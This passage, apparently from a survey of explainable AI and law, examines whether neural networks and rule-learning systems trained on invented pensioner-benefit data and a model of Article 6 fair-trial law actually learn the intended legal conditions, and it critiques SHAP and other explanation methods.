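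SHAP also understated how much the networks used one feature. After training on single-fail cases, the network hardly seemed to use the number of childcare hours or whether the applicant works. Rijsbosch takes this as a sign that the rationale was still imperfect, since the rule depends on both. But networks trained this way scored 94.84% on the condition for hours and rate. If the failing applicants in that test are spread evenly over the failing combinations, about 28% of them fail on hours alone, so a network that ignored hours could score at most about 86%. The networks must therefore have used hours a good deal.

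The work feature's low score has a simpler explanation. Rijsbosch's program sets an applicant's working hours to zero if the applicant does not work, so anyone with at least 15 working hours has a job. A network can therefore apply the rule perfectly without using the work feature. The low score is not a flaw in this case, even though the feature is part of the rule.

The highest SHAP scores were also a poor guide to what the network had learned. In the same network, nationality and residence permit had considerably more impact than other features that matter just as much under the rule, yet the condition that uses them had the lowest test score of the six, 90.93%. A developer who used the SHAP summary to decide what to fix would have started with hours and left nationality alone.

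### Why a wrong rule can get the right scores

A small example shows why these average scores are so uninformative. It uses only the distance condition and treats patient type and distance as yes/no features whose values are equally likely. The correct rule accepts in-patients' visitors who live near the hospital and out-patients' visitors who live far away. A network that has learned to reject only out-patients' visitors who live near the hospital wrongly accepts in-patients' visitors who live far away, so it scores 75% on a test with all four combinations.

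With two features there are only two orderings, so the Shapley value of patient type is

φ(type) = ½ [ v(type) − v(nothing) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(distance) ]

Under the correct rule, half of all applicants qualify, so v(nothing) is 0.5. Knowing only the patient type or only the distance leaves the chance of qualifying at 0.5. For a nearby in-patient, whose visitor qualifies, the formula gives each of these two features ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

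Under the wrong rule, three quarters of applicants qualify. All visitors of in-patients qualify, so v(type) is 1 for the same applicant. Only half of those who live nearby qualify, so v(distance) is 0.5. Patient type now gets ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375. The other values follow in the same way.

| Applicant | Correct rule: decision | Type | Distance | Wrong rule: decision | Type | Distance |
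| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-patient, near | accept | +0.25 | +0.25 | accept | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| In-patient, far | reject | −0.25 | −0.25 | accept | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Out-patient, near | reject | −0.25 | −0.25 | reject | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Out-patient, far | accept | +0.25 | +0.25 | accept | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Average size | | 0.25 | 0.25 | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The averages are identical, so a bar chart of them would look the same for a network that scores 100% and one that scores 75%.

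Other rules give the same result. There are 16 possible rules for two yes/no features. Two accept everybody or nobody, four depend on only one feature, and ten depend on both. All ten give each feature an average of 0.25. One of the ten is the exact opposite of the distance condition and would score 0% on the test.

With more features, the averages vary from rule to rule. But if SHAP fills in the hidden features independently, the exact average over all possible cases is still zero for a feature the network never uses and above zero for any feature it uses. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that a feature has little influence, while a high score shows only that the network uses the feature in some way. The results for the pensioner networks fit this. SHAP showed that the networks trained on 2,400 multiple-fail cases ignored the distance condition. Those trained on 50,000 had begun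 to use patient type and distance, but incorrectly.

### Individual values, interactions and causes

A defender of SHAP could blame the averaging, since the individual values in the table do differ. Being an out-patient counts in favour of some applicants and against others under the correct rule, but always counts against them under the wrong one. A plot with one dot per applicant, coloured by patient type, would show this difference, and an examiner who knew the distance condition would see that something was wrong.

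Individual values are easy to misread, though. The wrong rule accepts visitors of in-patients at any distance, so living nearby cannot hurt their applications. A visitor of an in-patient who lives nearby still gets −0.125 for distance, because living nearby lowers the chance of acceptance when the patient type is unknown.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that a positive SHAP score for a feature does not mean that raising the feature will raise the prediction. Its experiments measured how well explanations help users answer questions about the effect of changing a feature. A simulated user was right 93% to nearly 100% of the time with LIME explanations and 53% to 65% of the time with SHAP. Human participants with SHAP did no better than guessing. LIME has an advantage here because it fits its formula to altered copies of the case, which is close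 to testing what would happen if one feature changed.

Another remedy is to score pairs of features. One such measure is the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites. With only two features, it gives the pair a score of

v(both) − v(type) − v(distance) + v(nothing)

and gives each feature on its own the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed first. Under the correct rule, the features score 0 on their own and the pair scores 0.5 or −0.5, so the whole effect comes from the combination. Under the wrong rule, each feature and the pair all score 0.25 or −0.25. Interaction scores thus distinguish the two rules even after averaging their sizes. To tell the correct rule from its exact opposite, one also has to look at the signs.

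Neither Steging and colleagues nor Rijsbosch reports interaction scores, so nobody knows whether such scores would have exposed the flaw in the networks trained on 50,000 cases. An examiner would have to check the scores for 2,016 pairs of features against those expected from a correct network. The examiner could get the expected scores by running the same tool on a program that applies the benefit rule. Writing that program requires knowing the rule, and anyone who knows the rule can also build a condition test.

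*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews evidence of critical flaws in the usual definition of SHAP scores and describes a logic-based replacement, which starts from sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In the example, the correct rule always needs both features to guarantee a decision, but under the wrong rule "in-patient" alone guarantees acceptance. An examiner reading that explanation would immediately notice that distance was missing.

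A causal explanation would also work. For the visitor of a nearby in-patient, changing either feature reverses the decision under the correct rule, so both features are causes of the decision, whereas under the wrong rule only the patient type is. Explanations of these kinds come closer to describing what a network does with its features, and they are easy to read for a rule with two features. With 64 features, they are much harder to compute, and there may be very many of them.

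### Scoring explanations against known rules

If a network has not learned the intended rule, an explanation that matches the rule misdescribes the network. What a good score means therefore depends on whether the researchers compared the explanations with the intended rule or with what the network learned.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) avoided the problem in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* by using models that agree with the rule. They generated random formulas from yes/no variables and trained networks to zero loss for the tools that require access to a network's internals. They used a causal measure called responsibility as the correct answer. A variable's responsibility for the result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before changing this one affects the result. In "true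 or true", changing one variable has no effect until the other has changed, so each has a responsibility of ½.

Shapley values did poorly by this standard on non-monotonic formulas, a class that includes exclusive-or. They identified the right top variables in 40.4% of cases with three variables and 15.0% with ten. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample, was right in 3.0% and 0.4%. B-ReX did best, at 75.4% and 38.4%.

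Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues designed B-ReX to approximate responsibility, so it had an advantage. Shapley values define importance differently, so a mismatch with responsibility does not mean that a tool computed them incorrectly. But responsibility does distinguish the two distance rules, since both features have a responsibility of 1 in every case under the correct rule and an average of 0.625 under the wrong one.

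Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare explanations with the network itself, and report significant limitations in the nine tools they tested on images, time series and tables. For tables, they trained a network on three features, each with values in steps of 0.01, and defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. This definition can understate a feature's importance when a rule has a threshold. In the pensioner benefit, a similar step would be £100 of capital, which changes a correct decision only for people just above the £3,000 limit. Capital would have no importance for an applicant with £9,000, although that amount disqualifies them.

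Other ways of measuring an explanation's agreement with a network may give different results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three of them and shows that any two can rank the same explanations differently.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, prove that their explanations correctly describe the network. Their algorithm finds every actual cause of a prediction. Roughly, an actual cause is a smallest set of features whose change would have changed the prediction, possibly with some other features held at their actual values. The algorithm also accounts for dependencies between features, so changing one feature also changes those that follow from it. On every generated test case that both methods finished, it found the same causes as an exhaustive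 search.

They tried the algorithm on data from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, whose regulations define eligibility as a combination of yes/no conditions. They turned these into 20 features, ten of which follow from the other ten. The network predicted whether a review would find an error in a household's original assessment, not whether the household was eligible. Eligibility under the simplified rule was one of the inputs. After training on 30,639 households, the network was right about 62.8% of the test households, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer.

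The flagged households in the test set had only 11 different profiles, and the algorithm found a median of 23 causes for each. When Strobel and colleagues treated the features as independent, the median rose to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, because the prediction no longer changed once the dependent features were updated.

This experiment measures only agreement with the network. The regulation determines how the inputs depend on each other, but no written rule produced the labels, so there was no intended rule for the network to learn. The treatment of dependent features would still be useful for a case like Rijsbosch's work feature. An applicant who stopped working would have zero working hours, so work could be a cause of the decision even if the network looked only at the hours. The algorithm currently accepts only yes/no features, which rules out the ages,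 distances and noise values of the pensioner data. A list of 23 causes is also a lot for a caseworker to read.

In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) instead measure agreement with the intended rule. To explain how an image was classified, their method, FLUENT, chooses from a list of rules written by experts. They tested it on generated images containing 16 kinds of invented object. There are three classes, each with two rules, and each rule requires at least one object from each of two pairs and the absence of four others. For example, an image belongs to the class Kallow if it has an Alorn or a Vornex, and a Frib or a Voop, and none of four other objects.

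FLUENT trains one predictor for the class and a separate one for each kind of object. It then scores each of the six rules by how well the rule fits the predicted class and objects, allowing for each predictor's error rate, and gives the highest-scoring rule as the explanation. Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained image networks on 300 test images, and counted an explanation as correct if it named the rule the image was generated to satisfy.

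The best of the 12 networks led to the correct rule for 96.7% of the images. Accurate classification was not enough, since another network classified over 94% of the images correctly but led to the correct rule for only 54.0%. Its object predictors averaged 56.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The weakest classifier labeled 39.0% of the images correctly, little better than guessing among three classes, so it had clearly not learned the rules. FLUENT still named the correct rule for 69.7% of the images, because the object predictors supplied the missing information. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. They did not test whether the classifiers relied on the background of the images. This kind of explanation can show a user which rule an image satisfies, but if the same approach were applied to a pensioner network that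 ignored distance, it could cite the full benefit rule, including the distance condition.

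## Other learning methods on the pensioner benefit data

Tools like SHAP exist because people cannot read a rule directly from a network's weights. Some other learning methods produce rules that people can read, and researchers have tried several of them on the pensioner benefit data. These methods also decided about 99% of cases correctly but missed some of the benefit's conditions. The failure is therefore not specific to neural networks, although different methods missed different conditions.

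### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about single features, such as whether capital is above £3,000. The training program picks each question to separate eligible from ineligible applicants as well as possible. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random part of the data, and XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In the Groningen bachelor's thesis *Machine Learning Systems Rationale Analysis*, Wahl (2021) compared random forests and XGBoost with a neural network on the pensioner benefit. Even with more careful tuning and larger training sets than in 1993, neither tree method learned a completely sound rationale. Most of the networks trained on single-fail cases would also miss this strict standard.

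The exclusive-or in the distance condition is probably hard for a decision tree to learn. Suppose a tree has already split on age, marriage, absence and capital. Nearly everyone left is eligible, with perhaps 20 exceptions in a training set of 2,400. Splitting on the type of patient leaves the same proportion of exceptions on both sides, so it appears useless until the tree also splits on distance. Some of the 52 noise features will separate the exceptions slightly better by chance.

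Steging's (2018) master's thesis, *Explainable AI*, compared symbolic and neural methods on several artificial datasets. The systems reached high accuracy without learning all the rules behind the data, and learned some rules better than others. The systems learned the rules less well when several rules defined a dataset. If rejected cases in those datasets could fail several rules at once, part of the reason may be that few cases failed only one.

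The method in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) first trains a decision tree. It then describes each past case by its results on the tree's tests and treats the case as an argument for its outcome. A more specific case can defeat a more general one with the opposite outcome, and a new case gets a default decision unless the relevant past cases defeat that default. On 2,000 multiple-fail pensioner cases, the two versions of the method scored 99.5% and 99.6%, and an ordinary decision tree scored 99.6%.

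Paulino-Passos and Toni wanted to know whether the method could compete with decision trees, and explicitly left the rationale out of their study. Their accuracy figures do not show whether the model learned it. With the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues publish, a rule that checked only marriage, absence, capital and an age limit of 60 would ignore contributions, distance and sex, yet make only about 11 errors in 2,000 such cases, an accuracy of 99.5%. The paper's one worked explanation lists age, the fifth contribution, marriage, absence and capital, but not distance. It concerns a single applicant, so it does not prove that the model ignored distance, but the accuracy figures do not suggest that the model used it.

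### Programs that write rules

Možina and colleagues began with CN2, an established program that looks for a rule covering many cases with the same decision, sets those cases aside and looks for the next rule. They trained it on 70% of the 2,400 multiple-fail cases and tested it on the other 720. The co-authors who ran the experiment did not know the benefit's conditions. CN2 produced six rules, each giving a ground for refusal, and decided 99% of the test cases correctly. Four of the rules covered capital, age under 60, absence and marriage. The fifth was to refuse anyone who had missed both the second and the fourth contribution, one of the ten pairs of years that should lead to refusal. The sixth was to refuse anyone over 89, which is wrong. None of the rules covered distance or the higher age limit for men.

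Johnston and Governatori had already used the data in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (2003). In defeasible logic, a stronger rule can override a weaker one. Their program, HeRO, starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the rule that most increases the number of correctly decided cases. It cannot handle numbers, so they first converted ages, distances and amounts of capital into yes/no features, using what they knew about the benefit to choose the limits. The resulting rules grant the benefit by default, with five exceptions: the applicant is not the patient's spouse, is absent, is under 60, has more than £3,000, or has one particular combination of distance and patient type.

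These rules were 99.8% accurate on the ordinary data. On single-fail cases, HeRO scored 82%, compared with 77% for the best of the 1993 networks trained on multiple-fail cases. HeRO had missed the contributions condition, the age limit for men and half of the distance condition.

The contribution condition is hard for programs of this kind to learn because their rules cannot express a count. "At least four of five" becomes ten rules, one for each pair of missed years. If each condition fails half the time, only about a dozen training cases still depend on contributions once the program has learned the easy conditions, so each new rule corrects very few of them. Johnston and Governatori also report that their program could not search all the remaining possibilities on the computers they had.

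Another program, which looks for association rules, failed on quite different conditions. *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, 2000) ran it on 1,200 pensioner cases without the noise features. An association rule has the form "records with A usually also have B", and its confidence is the share of records with A that also have B. The program found with 100% confidence that people under 60 do not qualify, and that people who live too far from the in-patient they visit do not qualify either. But it missed the condition on contributions, and also those on marriage, absence and capital, which the networks learned most easily.

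The cause was the coding. The program looked only for features that occur together, and an applicant fails these conditions by lacking a feature. Visitors of out-patients who live too near also escaped it, because "near" and "out-patient" were both coded as absences. Bench-Capon and colleagues suggest giving every feature a second column for its opposite. (The printed counts do not fit the paper's description of the data. They include only 91 applicants under 60, whereas 100 in the age group and half of the other 500 rejected applicants would make well over 300. It is therefore unclear which mix of failures the program received.)

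### Reasons attached to individual cases

Možina and colleagues then tried to improve CN2's rules by adding reasons to a few of the training cases. Their extended program, ABCN2, accepts statements such as "this person was refused because the patient is an in-patient and the distance is too great". At least one of its rules must cover that case and include the stated reason. The expert only has to explain one decision, not formulate a general rule.

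To choose the cases, they repeatedly trained the program on part of the training set and tested it on the rest, then picked the case it misjudged most often. An expert explained that case, and the process started again. It ended after seven explained cases, when the program no longer misjudged any cases in these internal tests. The final rules got one of the 720 test cases wrong.

| Part of the benefit rule | CN2 | HeRO | ABCN2 |
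| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage and absence | found | found | found |
| Capital limit of £3,000 | found, at £2,900 | found, limit supplied | found, at £2,900 |
| Age limit of 60 | found | found, limit supplied | found |
| Higher age limit for men | missed | missed | missed |
| Contributions | one pair of years out of ten | missed | two pairs, and three rules that are too narrow |
| Distance, in-patients | missed | one rule for both, printed the wrong way round | found, at 735 instead of 750 |
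| Distance, out-patients | missed | | found, at 735 instead of 750 |
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 99% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

(This version of the data has a distance limit of 750 instead of 50.)

ABCN2 had the same cases as CN2 and found both halves of the distance condition, so the cases contained enough evidence for it. CN2 probably did not find both because it builds a rule one feature at a time, whereas the expert's reason gave ABCN2 the two features together. The higher age limit for men is different, because no decision in this dataset depended on it. The program could not misclassify a case by missing this limit, so the expert was never asked to explain such a case.

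The contributions rules remained poor, possibly because of the expert's reasons. The first reason listed three missed years, although two are enough for refusal, and ABCN2 has to keep every part of a reason in its rule. Three of its five contributions rules require three missed years. The rules refuse someone who missed exactly two years for only two of the ten possible pairs of years. Altogether, they refuse 16 of the 26 payment patterns that fail the condition, while CN2's single rule refuses eight. An earlier round had also produced a correct rule for the first and fifth years, but later rounds replaced it with narrower ones.

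A network has an advantage here because it can add up the five contributions and compare the total with a limit. Možina and colleagues make this point and cite Bench-Capon's results, but those came from the inverted network, which mostly reproduced the averages of the eligible cases. Rijsbosch's condition tests are better evidence, and the networks in them refused about 54% of the people who failed only on contributions. If all 26 patterns were equally common, CN2's rule would refuse 31% of these people, and ABCN2's rules, which were learned with an expert's help, would refuse 62%.

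The reasons also helped when some training labels were wrong. When 20% of the labels were replaced with random ones, half of which would be right anyway, about 10% were wrong, and CN2 scored 88.7% and ABCN2 92.0%. This probably overstates the benefit, because ABCN2 kept the explained cases that the researchers had selected from clean data. In a file with many mistakes, the case that the program misclassifies most often may well be one that an official decided wrongly.

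### Two offices that make different mistakes

In *PADUA* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, 2009), two programs argue about each case. The cases concern a related invented benefit, a housing allowance with five conditions. Its age limits are the same as the pensioner benefit's, but applicants need to have paid only three of the last five contributions, and members of the armed forces may live abroad. Two invented offices each hold 1,500 decisions, a third of them wrong. One office pays men from 60, and the other extends the armed forces exception to diplomats and the merchant navy.

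Each program draws association rules from its own office's decisions. One proposes a rule in favour of paying the applicant, the other replies with an exception or a counter-rule, and they continue until one has no reply. The result was correct in 95.8% of cases when the first office's program argued for payment, and in 92.7% when the second office's did. Three other classifiers based on association rules, trained on both offices' records combined, scored about 64%. Two decision trees scored 95.9% and 91.5%, so the arguing programs were no more accurate than the better tree.

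Wardeh and colleagues also report accuracy by condition, but the figures for capital, residence and contributions are identical in all ten trials, which looks like a copying error. The figures for the two built-in mistakes are more informative. Men aged 60 to 64 were correctly refused 87% of the time when the first office's program argued for payment and 97% when the second's did. For diplomats and the merchant navy, the corresponding figures were 95% and 73%. Each mistake was thus more likely to lead to a wrong decision when the program from the office that had made it argued for payment.

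This suggests a way to find errors without knowing the rule. On 1,500 new cases, the two arrangements disagreed about 288 and were both wrong about only five, so an expert could check just the disagreements. But this works only because the offices make different mistakes. If both had always ignored the same condition, the programs would have agreed.

The contributions condition again led to errors. In one example, the programs treated each year as a separate fact, and after 30 moves they wrongly accepted a man who had paid contributions in too few of the last five years. Someone had to specify that the five years belong together. The programs then argued first about only the contributions condition, used the answer in the main argument, and reached the right decision in eight moves.

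### Reading the rules for errors

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), who tested a rule-learning system on the benefit and tort data, point out that users can trace which rules apply to a case. This makes a wrong condition much easier to find than in a network. Anyone who knows what a pension is will question CN2's rule that people over 89 do not qualify. To find the same rule in a network, a tester would have to think of trying very old applicants. The training cases presumably included very few eligible people over 89. If eligible ages had been evenly spread up to 100, about a quarter of eligible applicants would have been over 89, and the rule would have lowered accuracy by far more than 1%.

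But someone has to read the rules carefully. HeRO's distance rule, as printed, refuses applicants who live near the hospital and are visiting an in-patient, though they should qualify. Johnston and Governatori still describe the rules as having "a very high correspondence to the original conditions". Možina and colleagues restate the rule as refusing applicants who live far away and are visiting an out-patient, which is also backwards, and credit HeRO with correctly identifying the rule for out-patients. Neither version can be the rule that scored 99.8%, because each would turn away about half of all eligible applicants. Somebody probably swapped a label. Readers can spot the mistake because HeRO produces rules that can be printed, which a network does not.

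A missing condition leaves no such trace, because HeRO's five exceptions read like a complete and sensible benefit rule. Only someone who knows that pensioners must also have paid contributions will notice that this requirement is missing. A reader can compare the rules with a statute line by line if one exists, but not when the aim is to discover an unknown rule from past decisions, which Možina and colleagues give as one use for these methods. Johnston and Governatori recommend adding a counting rule by hand if HeRO gives poor results and someone suspects that a counting condition exists. On the ordinary pensioner cases, however, HeRO scored 99.8% without the contributions condition, which would give nobody a reason to look for one.

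## Fair-trial cases with few, inconsistent and incomplete records

The pensioner and tort experiments used cases with every fact recorded and every label correct. Court files are usually fewer, have gaps and sometimes contradict one another. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) tested whether condition tests and single-fail training still help with such data. A program still generated the cases, but it used a real legal rule, the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

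### A model of Article 6

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints against states that have ratified the Convention. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) built a model of Article 6 from guides to the case law, with advice from an expert on the Court. The model is an abstract dialectical framework, here a tree. Each node has its own rule for whether to accept it, based only on the nodes directly below.

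The lowest level consists of 35 yes/no questions about a case, and the answers are called factors. Abstract factors combine these factors, five issues combine the abstract factors and some individual factors, and the verdict requires all five issues to hold.

In the published example, the government caused no unreasonable delays and the trial took a reasonable time, so the program accepts the abstract factor for timeliness. It also accepts those for an impartial tribunal, publicity, equality between the parties, access to a court and legal certainty. Together these establish the third issue, that the trial was fair and public. The other four issues also hold, so the program concludes that there was no violation. If the government had caused an unreasonable delay, the program would reject timeliness and therefore the third issue, which would change the verdict.

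The program's only error in 40 test cases (really 39, because one case is in both lists) was of this kind. In *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the researchers had wrongly recorded that the government caused no unreasonable delays, and correcting that factor gives the right verdict. Collenette and colleagues compare their 97% accuracy with 84% for an earlier machine-learning system on Article 6 cases. The comparison favours the program because people had taken its factors from finished judgments. One such factor, whether a trial took a reasonable time, is often the question the Court had to decide.

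The verdict formula has a problem once it's used to generate labels. In the model of Collenette and colleagues, no violation requires all five issues, while Steging and colleagues write the same formula for a violation:

Violation ⇔ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5

Both versions misstate the law. The Court cannot find a violation unless the first two issues hold, meaning that the applicant is a victim and the complaint is admissible. If they do, the Court should find a violation when any of the other three fails, which are that the trial was fair and public, that the applicant was presumed innocent, and that the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. Joining all five with "and" gives an inadmissible complaint and an unfair trial the same verdict. (The original program can report inadmissible cases separately.) This does not undermine the experiment, because the networks only had to learn the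 formula, but their verdicts are not predictions of what the Court would do. Below, a case "passes" if all five issues hold and "fails" otherwise.

### From test scores to new training cases

Steging and colleagues used a slightly different version of the model, with 32 factors. Their regular training set had 5,000 cases, half of them passing, and every failing case failed at least one issue. They trained three-layer networks on the factors and verdicts, and repeated the procedure 100 times with new data. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

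They then followed the three-step method from 2021, with retraining as an explicit fourth step:

1. The networks scored 99.49 on regular test cases, which is about 13 errors in 5,000.
2. For each issue, the program generated a condition test set of 5,000 cases, with random values for the factors of that issue.
3. The networks did worst on issues 3 and 5.
4. The researchers put this down to failing cases that usually fail several issues at once. They generated a single-fail training set of 5,000 cases, trained new networks and ran the same tests again.

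The factor counts in the table come from the published 35-factor model.

| Test set | Factors | Regular training | Tailored training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1, victim | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2, admissible | 3 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3, fair and public | 16 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4, presumed innocent | 3 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5, minimum rights | 12 | 94.94 | 99.08 |
| Regular test | 35 | 99.49 | 99.90 |

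Tailored training slightly raised accuracy on the regular test, whereas single-fail training had lowered it in the 2021 replication. The difference probably comes from the regular cases. If the program lets each issue hold or fail with equal probability, about 16% of failing cases fail only one issue, so learning each issue properly also improves accuracy on the regular test. In the pensioner data, fewer than 1% of rejections depended on a single condition.

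(The paper does not spell out how the program picked the failing issues. It can hardly have tossed a coin for every factor, because under the published rules a random case satisfies both issue 3 and issue 5 only about once in 930,000. Cases that fail issue 1 alone would then practically never occur, and yet the networks learned that issue perfectly.)

Calling the new training set "tailored" overstates how much the test results shaped it. The test scores showed that retraining was worthwhile, but the recipe for the new set gives no extra weight to issues 3 and 5, and anyone who knew the five issues could have written it without running any tests. As in 2021, the researchers also replaced the old cases instead of adding to them.

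### A gap inside the issue tests

Steging and colleagues attribute the low scores on issues 3 and 5 to complexity. This is plausible for issue 3, because its publicity factor works much like an exclusive-or. A trial satisfies the factor by being public when there is no reason for secrecy, or private when there is one.

Issue 5 is not complex in that sense. In the published model, a case passes it only when eleven facts all hold, such as having an interpreter, having time to prepare a defence and not having tried to escape trial. The twelfth factor, whether the applicant waived the right to defend themselves, cancels out of the formula and never affects the verdict. A single hidden node can represent such a rule. The issue is difficult because the eleven facts have 2,048 combinations, of which one passes and only eleven fail by a single fact. If the failing combinations are equally common,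 about 0.5% of the cases that fail issue 5 do so by a single fact.

The problem with the multiple-fail set therefore recurs among the facts within an issue. In a tailored set with 500 cases that fail only issue 5, a single fact would be responsible in about three. The issue test has the same problem. If half of its cases pass (the paper gives no figure), a network that ignored interpreters would get about one case in 5,000 wrong.

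On the same assumption, a score of 99.08 could mean that the tailored networks accepted about 0.9% of failing cases. A network could get this score and still accept everybody who was denied exactly one of the eleven safeguards, though the score does not show that the networks did this. A tester could check by building a test set for each factor, in which everything else in the issue is in order. The tree already contains all the information needed to build these sets.

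### Few cases, wrong facts, missing facts

Steging and colleagues imitated poor records by damaging the training data in one way at a time, and they kept the test sets clean. They published the results as curves averaged over 100 runs.

The small-sample experiments used training sets of 10 to 40,000 cases. More cases improved both the regular score and the issue scores, and networks trained on the tailored sets did better at every size. Their lead was largest with few cases, which is the usual situation in law, and shrank as both kinds of network approached a perfect score.

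To test inconsistency, the researchers flipped a share of all the factors, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and left the verdicts unchanged. A case that originally passed could then record that the applicant was never a victim but keep its old label. Tailored training gave the better regular score up to about 30% flipped factors, and better issue scores up to about 40%. Beyond that, both kinds of network scored zero or below.

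The share of passing cases that contradict the rule is much larger than the share of factors flipped. Under the published rules, every passing case has at least 24 factors for which changing any one changes the verdict. With 5% of factors flipped, the chance that all 24 keep their values is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so about 70% of passing cases contradict the rule. Learning anything from such data is therefore a better result than the percentages on the axis suggest. Networks can do so because a passing case with two flipped factors still looks much more like other passing cases than like most failing ones.

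The paper concludes that tailored data is better "regardless of the amount of inconsistency", on the grounds that files with more than 30% wrong facts are uncommon. This overstates what the curves show. Single-fail cases are probably also more vulnerable to heavy noise, because they may differ from passing cases in only one fact, and flipping that fact removes the evidence.

For missing facts, the researchers replaced a share of the values with 0.5, halfway between false and true. Tailored training was better at every level until all the facts were missing and both kinds of network could only guess. (The paper gives the size of the damaged sets as 50,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.)

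Random damage to the records is still a mild imitation of the flaws in real files. The paper's example of inconsistency is a case that counted as a violation twenty years ago but would not today. Random errors partly cancel out, but a change in the law alters many verdicts in the same direction, so a network trained on the old cases would learn the old rule. Steging and colleagues suggest that later work flip labels or groups of related facts. They also point out that real files should lack only irrelevant facts, while their program could delete the fact that decided the case.

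### Why train a network if the rule is known?

All these repairs need an agreed model of the law. Such a model could be used to decide cases directly, and Steging and colleagues concede that it would beat their networks on performance, rationale and explainability. They respond that the experiment was a controlled example, meant to show that a network's rationale can be checked and improved even with poor data.

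That justifies the experiment. According to Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, the project behind it studies how far knowledge used in reasoning can be recovered from data. Researchers can measure how well a rule has been recovered only if they already know the rule. The experiment is less useful to a court or benefits office deciding whether to use a network.

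For fields without a complete model, Steging's 2022 seminar slides recommend testing the parts that are known. For example, an official who knew only that pensioners must be 60 or 65 could take real applicants who had rightly received the benefit, change their ages to 40 and check that the network refuses them. The other conditions would still be satisfied, even if the official could not name them, provided that none depends on age. But such a test covers only the conditions somebody already knows about.

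Another reason to train a network is that the Article 6 model cannot extract factors from the text of a case. In *Responsible AI should be capable of logical reasoning* (University of Groningen, 2023), Verheij describes knowledge systems, which are built from rules that people put in, as always returning correct answers. The *Karanović* error shows that this depends on somebody supplying the right factors. In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) therefore trained language-processing networks to find the factors in the text of Strasbourg cases, a task for which nobody can write the rule, and used an expert-built model to reason from them. Steging's dissertation, subtitled "hybrid approaches for aligning learning and reasoning", is also about such combinations.

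### Labels that nobody can know

The 2023 experiment assumes that every case has a correct verdict, even where the record is damaged. In later work, Steging questions this assumption for real cases. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term label indeterminacy for data in which some correct labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them rests on unverifiable assumptions. Its example is recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered.

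Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, found the same difficulty at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision and sometimes disagree with the Chamber. If a system is meant to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions, the correct label is unknown for any case that never reached it. Their data on Article 6 contained 5,902 Chamber cases and only 191 Grand Chamber cases.

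They compared nine ways to handle the Chamber cases. The usual one in this research is to accept the Chamber's decision as correct. The others include dropping the Chamber cases, copying the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, and using the judges' individual votes, for example by counting a case as a violation if at least one judge voted for it. For each method, they trained a language-processing network on seven balanced samples of pre-2015 cases and tested it on later ones.

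For one ordinary Chamber case, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 (a near-certain non-violation) after training only on unanimous Chamber decisions to 0.93 (a near-certain violation) after training with any single vote for a violation counted as a violation. A second case showed an equally large gap, and Steging and Zbiegień found nothing in either case that explained it.

Part of the spread arises because counting a single vote as a violation turns some non-violations into violations, so the network is trained on more violations and predicts more of them everywhere. The networks were also poor predictors. On the 34 Grand Chamber test cases, those trained in the usual way had a correlation of −4.67 on the scale to 100, and the best method reached 23.11 with a standard deviation of 17. The results therefore don't show which method is best, and Steging and Zbiegień don't claim that they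 do. But a developer still has to choose one, and the choice can reverse the prediction for an individual applicant.

Some cases are also mislabelled. While preparing a new set of Strasbourg cases, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked an older, widely used set. Of its 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, only 652 were non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never decided whether there was a violation.

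### Experts and extracted reasons

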